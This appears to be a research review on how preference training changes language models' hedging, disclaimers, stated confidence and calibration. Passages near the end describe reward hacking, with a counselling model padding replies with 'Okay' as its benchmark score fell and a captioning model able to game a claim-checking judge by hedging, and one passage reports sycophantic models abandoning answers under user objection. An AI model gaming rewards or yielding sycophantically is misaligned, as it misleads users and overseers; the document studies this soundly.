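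Caveats about particular treatments were almost universal. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit on its use or a statement that the drug was not a first-choice treatment. One of the two exceptions came from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Answers to patients were also less specific. When models mentioned two antipsychotics as an add-on treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 answers to clinicians and in 4 of 82 answers to patients and caregivers. Patients instead read that doctors "sometimes" add a low dose. Leaving out the details may be sensible caution, since patients can't prescribe for themselves, but counting disclaimers wouldn't detect it.

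### What developers now ask for

The two companies whose early models showed these habits now have written policies on them. OpenAI's is part of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. In the first draft, from May 2024, OpenAI ranked answers in the same order that Fein and colleagues later used to test reward models, with "no answer" in the middle. In later versions it also told models to avoid excessive hedging, needless disclaimers and reminders that they are AI.

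Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists unnecessary warnings, disclaimers and caveats among the over-cautious behaviours to avoid. It also directs Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Both companies therefore want fewer routine warnings and more accurate statements of doubt.

Removing needless caveats can conflict with preserving warranted expressions of uncertainty, because a reward that penalises all cautious wording will remove both. The rubric that Gaebler and colleagues built from Anthropic's constitution shows one way to avoid this. Each criterion measures a single behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it. For example, they scored excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately, not as opposite ends of one scale. A developer could likewise score needless caveats and overstated certainty separately and penalise both.

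When Gaebler and colleagues increased the reward for fulfilling requests, the trained models became more helpful and also more harmful. Developers who want fewer warnings may face a similar trade-off. Gaebler and colleagues' finding on sycophancy also showed that a written policy is only weak evidence of what training rewarded.

### Deliberate change or side effect?

Some of the reduction in caution was clearly deliberate. Constitutional AI explicitly aimed to remove evasive replies, and the later policies on caveats suggest a similar aim. Other changes could be side effects. If AI judges or reward models give hedged text lower scores, they may do the same to disclaimers, and later preference training could then remove disclaimers without anyone intending it. Research on [whether models have become more assertive] concerns a related but distinct change, since an answer can lose its disclaimer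 without its claims becoming more confident.

Released models can't show which explanation is right, because a developer may change the pretraining data, the example answers, the preference data, the reward and the strength of the KL penalty between one release and the next. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the decline to particular updates. Suppose an older model adds a disclaimer to 26% of its medical answers and its successor to 1%. Several histories of the successor would produce the same result:

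| What happened to the successor | Share after SFT | Δr/β for disclaimers | Share after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training removed the disclaimers | 26% | −3.5 | 1% |
| The example answers contained few disclaimers | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| Both stages reduced them | 10% | −2.4 | 1% |
| Preference training slightly favoured them | 0.3% | +1.2 | 1% |

In the last case, raters liked disclaimers, yet the new model has far fewer than the old one. Comparing the two released models therefore isn't enough to determine even whether the reward favored or penalized disclaimers.

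Tests through an API (a direct connection for software) also leave out anything a company adds in its own app. A developer might have moved the warning from the model's answer to a notice on the screen. Sharma and colleagues suggest that future work compare the API with the app.

Comparing dated versions of one model is slightly cleaner. The share of GPT-4o's answers about mammograms that contained a disclaimer fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and 0% in November. Changes to the fine-tuning are a more likely cause than pretraining a new model from scratch, though OpenAI hasn't published what it changed. In the May 2024 draft of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked for short disclaimers on medical topics, so deliberate removal is less likely. But OpenAI also asked models to recommend a professional where appropriate, and GPT-4o could have kept doing that, since the count didn't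 include such recommendations.

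## When does preference training make a model more assertive?

Preference training can make a model more assertive when the reward is lower for hedged answers than for other kinds of answers, as it usually is in tests of reward models. Two studies compared models before and after such training, though neither followed a training run step by step. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases and found more hedges than strengtheners before RLHF, and the reverse after it. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to score their own confidence and found that the scores moved towards the top of the scale after training.

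### Base models against RLHF models

Zhou and colleagues gave their multiple-choice questions to models from different stages of training. They tested davinci (a base model), text-davinci-002 (after SFT) and text-davinci-003 (after RLHF) from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They also tested Meta's LLaMA 2 base models and the chat versions, which were trained with both SFT and RLHF. The base and SFT models produced more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF models produced more strengtheners than hedges. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that RLHF introduces the preference for strengtheners.

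They also counted markers in 125,244 answers from nine models in public use in 2023: three from OpenAI, three LLaMA 2 models and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. Most of their prompts asked the model to express its certainty.

| What the prompt asked for | Number of prompts | Any marker | Strengthener | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 24 | 71% | 24% | 15% |
| Certainty and step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 57% | 24% | 20% |
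| All prompts except the bare question | 48 | 57% | 20% | 14% |

Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than hedges. Claude 2 was more balanced, and the two smallest models, LLaMA 2 7B and Claude Instant, used more hedges than strengtheners, so RLHF doesn't always produce the reversal.

Only 53% of the answers with a strengthener were right, and 17% of all wrong answers had one. The models hedged about as many of their wrong answers. If 14% of answers contained a hedge and 68% of those were wrong, then about 9.5% of all answers were both hedged and wrong, compared with 9.4% for strengtheners. Strengtheners were more common than hedges overall mostly because they appeared in more than twice as many right answers.

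The table also doesn't account for a large group of answers. Across the 48 prompts, 57% of answers had a marker, but at most 34% had a strengthener or a hedge. Zhou and colleagues put phrases of intermediate certainty in a third category, and at least 23% of answers must have had only markers of that kind. If training moved a model from "I'm not sure" to one of these middle phrases, hedges would disappear without any rise in strengtheners.

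### Why strengtheners rise when raters don't favour them

In the public preference data, raters preferred plain text to text with a strengthener, yet RLHF models use many strengtheners. This is likely because the prompts asked for a marker, so a plain statement would have been a poor response. That left strengtheners and hedges, and raters liked hedges least.

A small preference for strengtheners over hedges can be enough to make strengtheners the more common of the two. Suppose that before RLHF 60% of a model's marked answers contain a hedge and 40% contain a strengthener. In the public data, raters chose hedged text 8% less often than strengthened text. If that means they chose hedged text 46% of the time and strengthened text 54%, the reward gap is 0.16. The share of strengtheners would then rise from 40% to 56% at β = 0.25, and to 77% at β = 0.1. This is only an illustration, because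 neither OpenAI's nor Meta's training used exactly these data, and neither company's reward scale is known.

When nobody asks for a marker, the same ranking should produce plain statements. This is consistent with the nine models' answers to the bare question, which included a marker only 5% of the time. The survey's main table has no bare-question figure for the base models, so it can't show how much of that plainness came from preference training.

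### What else differed between the models

The GPT-3 models in this comparison differ in more than their training method. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model than davinci, and that base model was also trained on code. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 better isolates the effect of RLHF, but the two are separate commercial releases, and OpenAI may also have changed the example answers or the training data.

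The LLaMA 2 comparison covers only the base model and the finished chat model, so it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF. SFT can matter far more than the later training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 7B recalled information from its prompt at each public stage. Failures fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 for the final model. Someone comparing only the first and last models might credit reinforcement learning with an improvement that came mostly from SFT. Hedging could behave quite differently, but the LLaMA 2 figures can't rule out the same pattern.

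The format of the prompt is another difference, because a chat model normally receives a question wrapped in a chat format that its base model never saw. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured the effect of format on a related quantity: wrong answers that a model gave with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Out of 22,267 factual questions, they found:

| Model | Base model | Tuned model, chat format | Tuned model, same plain format as the base |
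|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They attribute most of the increase to the changed weights. For Mistral, about half the increase remained when the format was the same. For Llama, only about 15% did, so most of that increase depended on the chat format. These counts measure internal confidence, and wording may depend more or less on format. The counts still show that a base model and a chat model can differ a great deal for reasons that have little to do with what raters preferred.

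The stage comparison also counts phrases over all answers, right and wrong together, so it makes no allowance for differences in accuracy.

### How this fits with InstructGPT

InstructGPT was also trained with RLHF, yet its developers reported that it hedged too much on simple questions. Both findings can be true. Ouyang and colleagues studied a different model, whose labellers had instructions to reward humility, and their open-ended question about the pumpkin allowed several possible outcomes. A multiple-choice question has one right option, so a model that has picked it has less reason to say that the answer depends on circumstances.

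The two studies also measured different things. Zhou and colleagues compared the number of strengtheners with the number of hedges, while Ouyang and colleagues noticed hedging on questions that didn't need it. A model could write "I'm confident" in a quarter of its exam answers and still say that nobody can predict what happens to the pumpkin, in words that may not be on a list of common hedges.

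### Stated scores before and after

Leng and colleagues asked each model to answer a question and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10, instead of using phrase lists. They tested two existing pairs of models: a Llama 3 8B model before and after PPO, and the Allen Institute's Tülu 2 7B before and after DPO. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the SFT models' scores covered a fairly wide range. After PPO or DPO, the scores clustered near the top of the scale.

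They suspected that reward models favour high confidence scores whatever the quality of the answer, and tested this on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. They appended random scores to the answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so the scores carried no information about quality. The table shows the results for four kinds of comparison, as percentages of the pairs on which each reward model had a preference.

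| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B reward model | Tülu 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores: better answer wins | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Better answer with a low score against worse answer with a high score: better answer wins | 41% | 48% | 64% |
| Same better answer twice: high score wins | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Same worse answer twice: high score wins | 87% | 94% | 59% |

ArmoRM and the Llama 3 model are ordinary reward models. ArmoRM picked the better answer 92% of the time without scores, but only 41% when the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score. The last row is the clearest evidence of a fault, because a well-calibrated judge would favour a low score on a poor answer. ArmoRM favoured the high score less often on worse answers than on better ones (87% against 97%), so answer quality had some influence.

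Tülu 2 isn't a conventional reward model, but a DPO model implies a reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. By that measure, Tülu 2 favoured the high score only about 60% of the time, a much weaker bias than the reward models showed. Its own stated scores also clustered at the high end after DPO, so something other than a strong bias towards high scores may have contributed.

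A high confidence score on a rejected answer is sometimes defensible, because the worse answer in RewardBench isn't always wrong and the instruction asked for confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness". Leng and colleagues also note that preference data seldom contain stated confidence scores, so the reward models were judging unusual text. But a policy trained with these reward models would face the same problem whenever a prompt asked it for a score.

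### Did ordinary PPO make the scores less reliable?

Leng and colleagues then ran PPO themselves, on 20,480 prompts, starting from SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. None of the prompts in the ordinary run asked for a confidence score, so any effect on the confidence scores the models stated had to come from training on other text. They tested the models on six datasets, once with direct answers and once with step-by-step reasoning.

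The first table gives the ECE of the stated scores after SFT and after ordinary PPO (lower is better).

| Dataset | Llama, direct | Llama, reasoning | Mistral, direct | Mistral, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.861 → 0.884 | 0.437 → 0.257 | 0.863 → 0.868 | 0.412 → 0.415 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 → 0.068 | 0.094 → 0.086 | 0.095 → 0.097 | 0.112 → 0.113 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 → 0.173 | 0.193 → 0.177 | 0.163 → 0.177 | 0.191 → 0.187 |
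| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.461 → 0.425 | 0.444 → 0.473 | 0.331 → 0.334 | 0.366 → 0.368 |
| Object counting | 0.505 → 0.508 | 0.455 → 0.365 | 0.508 → 0.501 | 0.486 → 0.460 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 → 0.408 | 0.464 → 0.431 | 0.413 → 0.430 | 0.486 → 0.478 |

The second table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

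| Dataset | Llama, direct | Llama, reasoning | Mistral, direct | Mistral, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.518 → 0.502 | 0.514 → 0.523 | 0.575 → 0.583 | 0.528 → 0.523 |
| SciQ | 0.607 → 0.651 | 0.650 → 0.676 | 0.588 → 0.550 | 0.624 → 0.579 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.589 → 0.582 | 0.616 → 0.629 | 0.560 → 0.559 | 0.621 → 0.624 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.551 → 0.544 | 0.575 → 0.585 | 0.576 → 0.557 | 0.607 → 0.591 |
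| Object counting | 0.521 → 0.499 | 0.510 → 0.502 | 0.499 → 0.500 | 0.507 → 0.499 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.518 → 0.494 | 0.557 → 0.561 | 0.502 → 0.489 | 0.537 → 0.528 |

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO degraded calibration, but their figures are mixed. ECE got worse in 11 of the 24 comparisons and better in 13, and its average improved slightly, from 0.378 to 0.362. AUC fell in 15 of the 24, and its average went from 0.560 to 0.555, so the scores were barely informative both before and after PPO.

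The models did become more assertive after PPO, but their improved accuracy obscures this. If a model is overconfident at every score level, its ECE equals its average stated confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE recovers the average confidence. For Llama with reasoning on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257, which implies that average stated confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. The ECE improved because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

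The same sum rose in all 24 comparisons, from an average of 94.5% to 95.6%. It overstates average confidence if a model is underconfident at some score levels, but scores this high leave little room for underconfidence. PPO therefore seems to have slightly raised stated confidence in every comparison, even though it was already very high. For a Mistral model that Leng and colleagues tested on the same datasets before and after DPO, the sum rose in 10 of 12 comparisons.

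A second PPO run tests the bias more directly. Leng and colleagues added the request for a score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the ordinary reward model, for comparison with two altered rewards of their own. On GSM8K with direct answers, Llama had an accuracy of 10.46%, an ECE of 0.8954 and an AUC of exactly 0.5. Accuracy and ECE add up to 100%, as they would for a model that always states 10 out of 10. Both object-counting tests show the same pattern, and the sum averaged 99.2% over all twelve Llama tests. Mistral, whose reward model Leng and colleagues had trained on different data, changed much less.

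A model that states its answer more confidently may be no harder to talk out of it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined five open model families and found that post-training made them far firmer when their context contained a claim. It also made them give up answers they had stated when the user objected, and how often they did so was unrelated to how firmly they held the answer.

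### Other rewards that remove hedges

A reward can discourage hedging without being designed to. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising long answers does this, because a policy trained to be brief will drop its hedges, and the reward will then depend more on how confident the answer sounds. The study didn't directly test whether the trained policy relied more on stated confidence, and it used only one dataset, reward model and policy. But developers often penalise length to stop padding, so the idea deserves a proper test.

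Other developers penalise hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training an image-captioning model with a reward from a judge that checks the claims in each caption. The model could game this reward by hedging most of its claims, so the researchers count words such as "possibly", "seems" and "might be". A caption gets one free hedge for every 90 words, and each further hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so a caption with five excess hedges keeps 61% of its reward. The need for this safeguard suggests that a judge that checks claims can encourage hedging, whereas ordinary reward models discourage it.

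### Is there a series over one training run?

No one seems to have published a count of hedges at successive steps of a single preference-training run. Studies of wording under RLHF compare models before and after training, and studies that track changes during training cover only related quantities.

The closest study concerns a habit of wording other than assertiveness. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. Over 200 training steps, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The reward rose throughout, while the model's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

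In a second run, another language model looked for such habits every five steps and wrote penalties for them. "Okay" also spread in that run until a penalty covered it. If "almost none" means 1%, a change as large as the one in the first run, but in the opposite direction, would be enough to cut a hedge from 60% of answers to 1%. So 200 steps can be enough to greatly change how often a model uses a stock phrase, at least with this model and reward.

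Baldo and colleagues also trained the model to write stories, and the habits it learned spread to its reasoning traces, which the reward model never scored. The share of traces that named the online forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Changes in hedging might likewise spread from a model's answers to its reasoning.

Internal confidence also changes gradually. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) trained a model by GRPO against ArmoRM, the reward model that almost always favoured high scores in the test above. The entropy of the first token of an answer fell steadily from one epoch (a full pass through the training prompts) to the next, so the model's openings became more predictable. An answer can open more predictably without sounding more certain, so this is only indirect evidence about wording.

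*LoVeC* (2025) reports this full series of stated-confidence figures for Llama 3 8B Instruct on long answers, under a reward designed to improve calibration. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness.

| Training step | Mean reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 9.1 | 15.2 | 51.1 |
| 1,500 | 23.7 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 52.7 |
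| 3,000 | 26.6 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 54.2 |
| 4,500 | 28.1 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 55.8 |
| 5,667 | 29.8 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 57.0 |

Nearly half of the improvement in calibration error came in the first 1,500 steps, about a quarter of the run. Stated confidence can therefore change quickly in response to a reward. But this reward encourages the opposite of what ordinary reward models encourage, so the table doesn't show how fast training with ordinary reward models makes a model overconfident.

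Comparing a model only before and after training can miss much of what happens in between. *Inherited, Not Invented* tracked the word "wait" in the reasoning of OLMo 3 7B during reinforcement learning on maths problems, with a reward for correct answers. The word appeared 4.9 times per thousand tokens at the start, peaked at 17.0 at step 1,900 and fell to 12.4 in the final released model. Comparing only the first and last models would show that the word became two and a half times as common, but would miss the later decline.

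Measuring hedging only before and after training can't show whether hedges disappeared early or were still declining when training stopped, whether they disappeared first from right answers or wrong ones, or whether a shorter run would have kept the useful ones. Researchers also can't tell whether SFT had already removed the hedges before preference training began unless they test the SFT model too.

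Some of this can be tested with public checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists them for several model families, including OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with separate versions after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) has already tested stated confidence in SFT, DPO and later checkpoints from the OLMo and Tülu 3 families on about 4,800 factual questions. Counting hedges in answers to the same questions would take little extra work.

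Such a count would compare training stages but not the steps within each one. The step-by-step releases that these studies use come from the OLMo 3 runs that rewarded correct maths or working code. To track hedging under a preference reward, researchers would need a run that used such a reward and saved intermediate checkpoints.

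## Does the loss of hedging go together with a loss of calibration?

Preference training can remove most of a model's hedges without making its answers less accurate, and its wording then becomes a worse guide to which answers are right. For example, a model might get 67 of the same 100 questions right before and after training, but drop most of its hedges.

| | Plain statements | Right | Hedged answers | Right |
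|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 51 (85%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| After | 95 | 65 (68%) | 5 | 2 (40%) |

The model hedged on 24 of its 33 wrong answers before training and on only 3 of them afterwards. A reader who acts on plain statements and looks up the rest would have acted on 9 wrong answers before training and 30 after. If readers still treated plain statements as 85% reliable and hedged ones as 40% reliable, as they were before training, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the wording would rise from zero to 0.16.

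Internal confidence need not change in this example. The model might still give its wrong answers lower probabilities but have stopped expressing that uncertainty in words. Whether real models do this depends partly on how preference training affects internal confidence.

### Internal confidence before and after post-training

OpenAI published an early comparison in its GPT-4 technical report, which showed that the model's calibration got worse with RLHF. Few developers have published one since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for nine more recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They offer this as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. Still, most of the evidence on newer models has to come from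 outside the companies that make them.

An older experiment suggested that the damage might be shallow. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they could see the lettered options. Versions trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very badly calibrated. The researchers then adjusted the temperature $T$, which rescales the probabilities $p_i$ of the options:

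$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. If a model gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to about 68% and 11% each. The options stay in the same order, so the model's top choice doesn't change. That temperature largely fixed calibration on three different tests. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't correct.

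Newer models show a clear drop in calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models with their base versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and ran each finished model with and without its chat format. The table gives the ECE of the probabilities each model assigned to the four options.

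| Model | Base | Finished model, plain prompt | Finished model, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

All six models became more accurate and worse calibrated. The changed weights raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. The format accounted for about half of the increase in the Llama models and almost none of it in the smaller Qwen model.

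Comparing a base model with a finished one can't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested a Mistral 7B base model, a version after SFT, and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This points to preference training as the source of the miscalibration, but results from one model family are weak evidence.

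### Why preference training sharpens the answers

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes the difference to the training losses. Pretraining and SFT use a proper loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If 70% of the training examples give answer A to a question, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. DPO's loss does not have this property.

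Suppose a base model, asked for the capital of Mauritania, gives Nouakchott 70% and Nouadhibou 30%, and these probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose the people labelling the pairs are equally unsure and choose Nouakchott 70% of the time. Under DPO at β = 0.25, the optimal odds are the starting odds times the fourth power of the labellers' odds, 2.33 × 2.33⁴, or about 69 to 1. This raises the model's probability for Nouakchott to 98.6%, although the model and the labellers both started at 70%. Even at β = 1, the probability rises to 84%.

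Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, study the same effect under the name preference collapse. It occurs when

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)} > P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)$$

so that the policy's relative probability for the chosen answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$ exceeds the share of people who prefer it. They argue that the habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

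In the Nouakchott example, training multiplied the log-odds by 1 + 1/β, which is 5. A temperature of 5 would undo this exactly and return the model to 70%. This works because the labellers' doubts matched the model's. If they had always favoured the more familiar name, training would have pushed the log-odds towards that name on every question, including those where that name was wrong, and no single temperature could reverse that.

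### What it takes to restore calibration

How well a single temperature corrects calibration therefore gives a rough idea of how the model's confidence has changed. Xiao and colleagues tested temperature scaling on four models trained with RLHF or DPO, fitting the temperature on a validation set. They compared it with fine-tuning on 3,000 exam questions with the right answers, which again trains the model with a proper loss.

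| Model | ECE after preference training | With one temperature | After fine-tuning on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu version) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

A single temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error, so roughly half of the distortion was a simple exaggeration of the model's confidence. The fine-tuning removed more, and accuracy rose by one to four points. In comparisons of open-ended answers, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the originals, so they kept the benefits of preference training. The fine-tuning's advantage over the temperature was partly specific to the training questions, though. On a separate set of science questions, the temperature did as well as the fine-tuning for the Llama model and better for Vicuna.

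Xiao and colleagues picked these four models because their calibration was notably poor. They left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B, which was decently calibrated in their tests. The table therefore shows how bad calibration can get, and the typical model may be better.

Other ways to restore calibration need no labelled answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence to correct that of a finished model. On medical exam questions, this cut the ECE of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with SFT and DPO from 25.2% to 5.4%. For GPT-4o, it used Google's Gemma 3 12B as the guide and cut ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF shifts calibration by different amounts in different places.

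The results don't quite establish that the finished models still had the information and needed only a correction. Fine-tuning on right answers can teach a model new information as well as uncover what it already had, and a base model used as a guide supplies information from outside the finished model. A low ECE isn't enough evidence on its own either. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, the error fell almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing. The temperature results are better evidence that the information survived, because a temperature adds only one number, but they would be more convincing with a measure of ranking such as AUC alongside the ECE.

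### How wording and internal confidence come apart

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, distinguish factual calibration, where expressed confidence matches accuracy, from faithful calibration, where it matches the model's internal confidence. A model can have one without the other. Suppose its internal confidence is 90% on half of the questions and 50% on the rest, and it answers 90% of the first half and 50% of the second correctly. If it expresses 70% confidence in every answer, its factual calibration looks perfect because it is right 70% of the time overall. But its expressed confidence is 20 points off its internal confidence on every question, and a reader can't tell which answers are more reliable.

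Token probability, hedging and stated confidence can diverge because they come from different points in the text. The token probability comes from the point where the model writes the answer, such as "Nouakchott". The hedge often comes earlier, when the model opens with "It's" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's". A stated confidence score usually comes after the answer. Preference training changes each of these separately, according to the difference in reward between the options at that point. It rewards the connection between them only if the people or judges who supply the labels can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

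The three measures move differently in practice. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on three multiple-choice tests. It measured the probability each model gave its chosen answer, then showed the model that answer and asked for the probability that it was right. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, as percentages.

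| Test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 7.7 → 11.5 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

On school science, the model was as accurate as before and its token probabilities were about as well calibrated, but its average stated confidence rose by 41 points, from 33 points below its accuracy to 8 points above. The ECE of its stated confidence improved only because the base model had been so underconfident. On MMLU, the same rise made ECE worse because the questions were harder and the model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by more.

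The base model's average stated confidence was about 48% on each of the three tests, even though they differed in difficulty. Post-training raised that average to about 91% on each test, but didn't cause its failure to track difficulty, which was already present in the base model.

Stated confidence rose in all nine combinations of model and test. The ECE of token probabilities worsened in all nine, from an average of 4.9% to 13.2%. The ECE of stated confidence improved in six and worsened in three, which resembles the mixed results Leng and colleagues got with PPO.

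Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got a different result for stated scores, whose calibration worsened after post-training in all six of their models. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the two studies asked for confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a model's confidence in each of the four options in turn, including the three wrong ones, whereas Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had picked. A model that gives 90% for every option is 65 points off in the first design, because only a quarter of the options are right, and 8 points off in the second if its accuracy is 82%.

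Their other experiment shows that a model's confidence in an answer can depend on where the answer appears to come from. They gave a model a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. The same answer appeared either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's. The models were more confident when the answer looked like their own, by 18 points on average for stated percentages and 27 points when they chose from a scale of phrases running from "very low" to "very high". The difference was 16 points when measured by the probability of the word "true", so the bias isn't confined to what the model writes. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without any retraining.

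### How much a hedge tells you about internal confidence

Liu and Cohan's averages for phrases such as "I think", taken over repeated samples, show how well readers could judge a model's internal confidence if they learned how that model uses its hedges. They tested 13 finished models on 11 datasets. In every model, the averages predicted internal confidence better on new questions from the same dataset than on other datasets. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one. A reader who had learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" on trivia questions would have to learn it again for another kind of question.

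Different phrases also stood for rather similar levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan divided the standard deviation of each model's averages by their mean, and found values from 0.08 to 0.29. Qwen3 32B's value was 0.17. If its phrases averaged 0.8, most of them would fall roughly between 0.66 and 0.94, which leaves little room to tell "likely" from "possibly". Larger models used their phrases more consistently, but didn't spread them further apart.

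The ranking of phrases from most to least confident looked more stable, with a rank correlation between datasets of at least 0.68 for most models. But Liu and Cohan had counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases. When they removed it, the correlation dropped notably for most models, including from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though Qwen3 1.7B kept its ordering. Much of the consistency therefore came from whether there was a hedge at all.

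The distinction that preference training is most likely to erase is the one between hedged and unhedged answers. If 95 answers out of 100 are unhedged, readers have little to judge the model's confidence by, and small differences in wording among the five hedged answers don't make up for that.

Liu and Cohan tested models only after post-training, so their results don't show whether hedges tracked internal confidence better before it. They also told the models to hedge when uncertain, which ordinary users don't do.

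### What readers do with the wording

Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond when a model's wording is unreliable. In a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries, participants could either rely on each answer from an AI agent called Marvin or look it up later. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on them would earn nothing overall.

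The first setting tested opening words alone, and people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengtheners. Three new groups of 25 people then played 50 rounds with feedback. For one group, Marvin always used strengtheners with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. After about 20 rounds, people in that group followed his wording almost perfectly, and they made the better choice in 97% of all rounds.

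For the other two groups, Zhou and colleagues altered five of the first 20 answers and kept the last 30 rounds calibrated. The overconfident Marvin gave five wrong answers with a strengthener, and the underconfident Marvin gave five right answers with a hedge.

| Marvin's wording in the first 20 rounds | Better choice made, first 20 rounds | Better choice made, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
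| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

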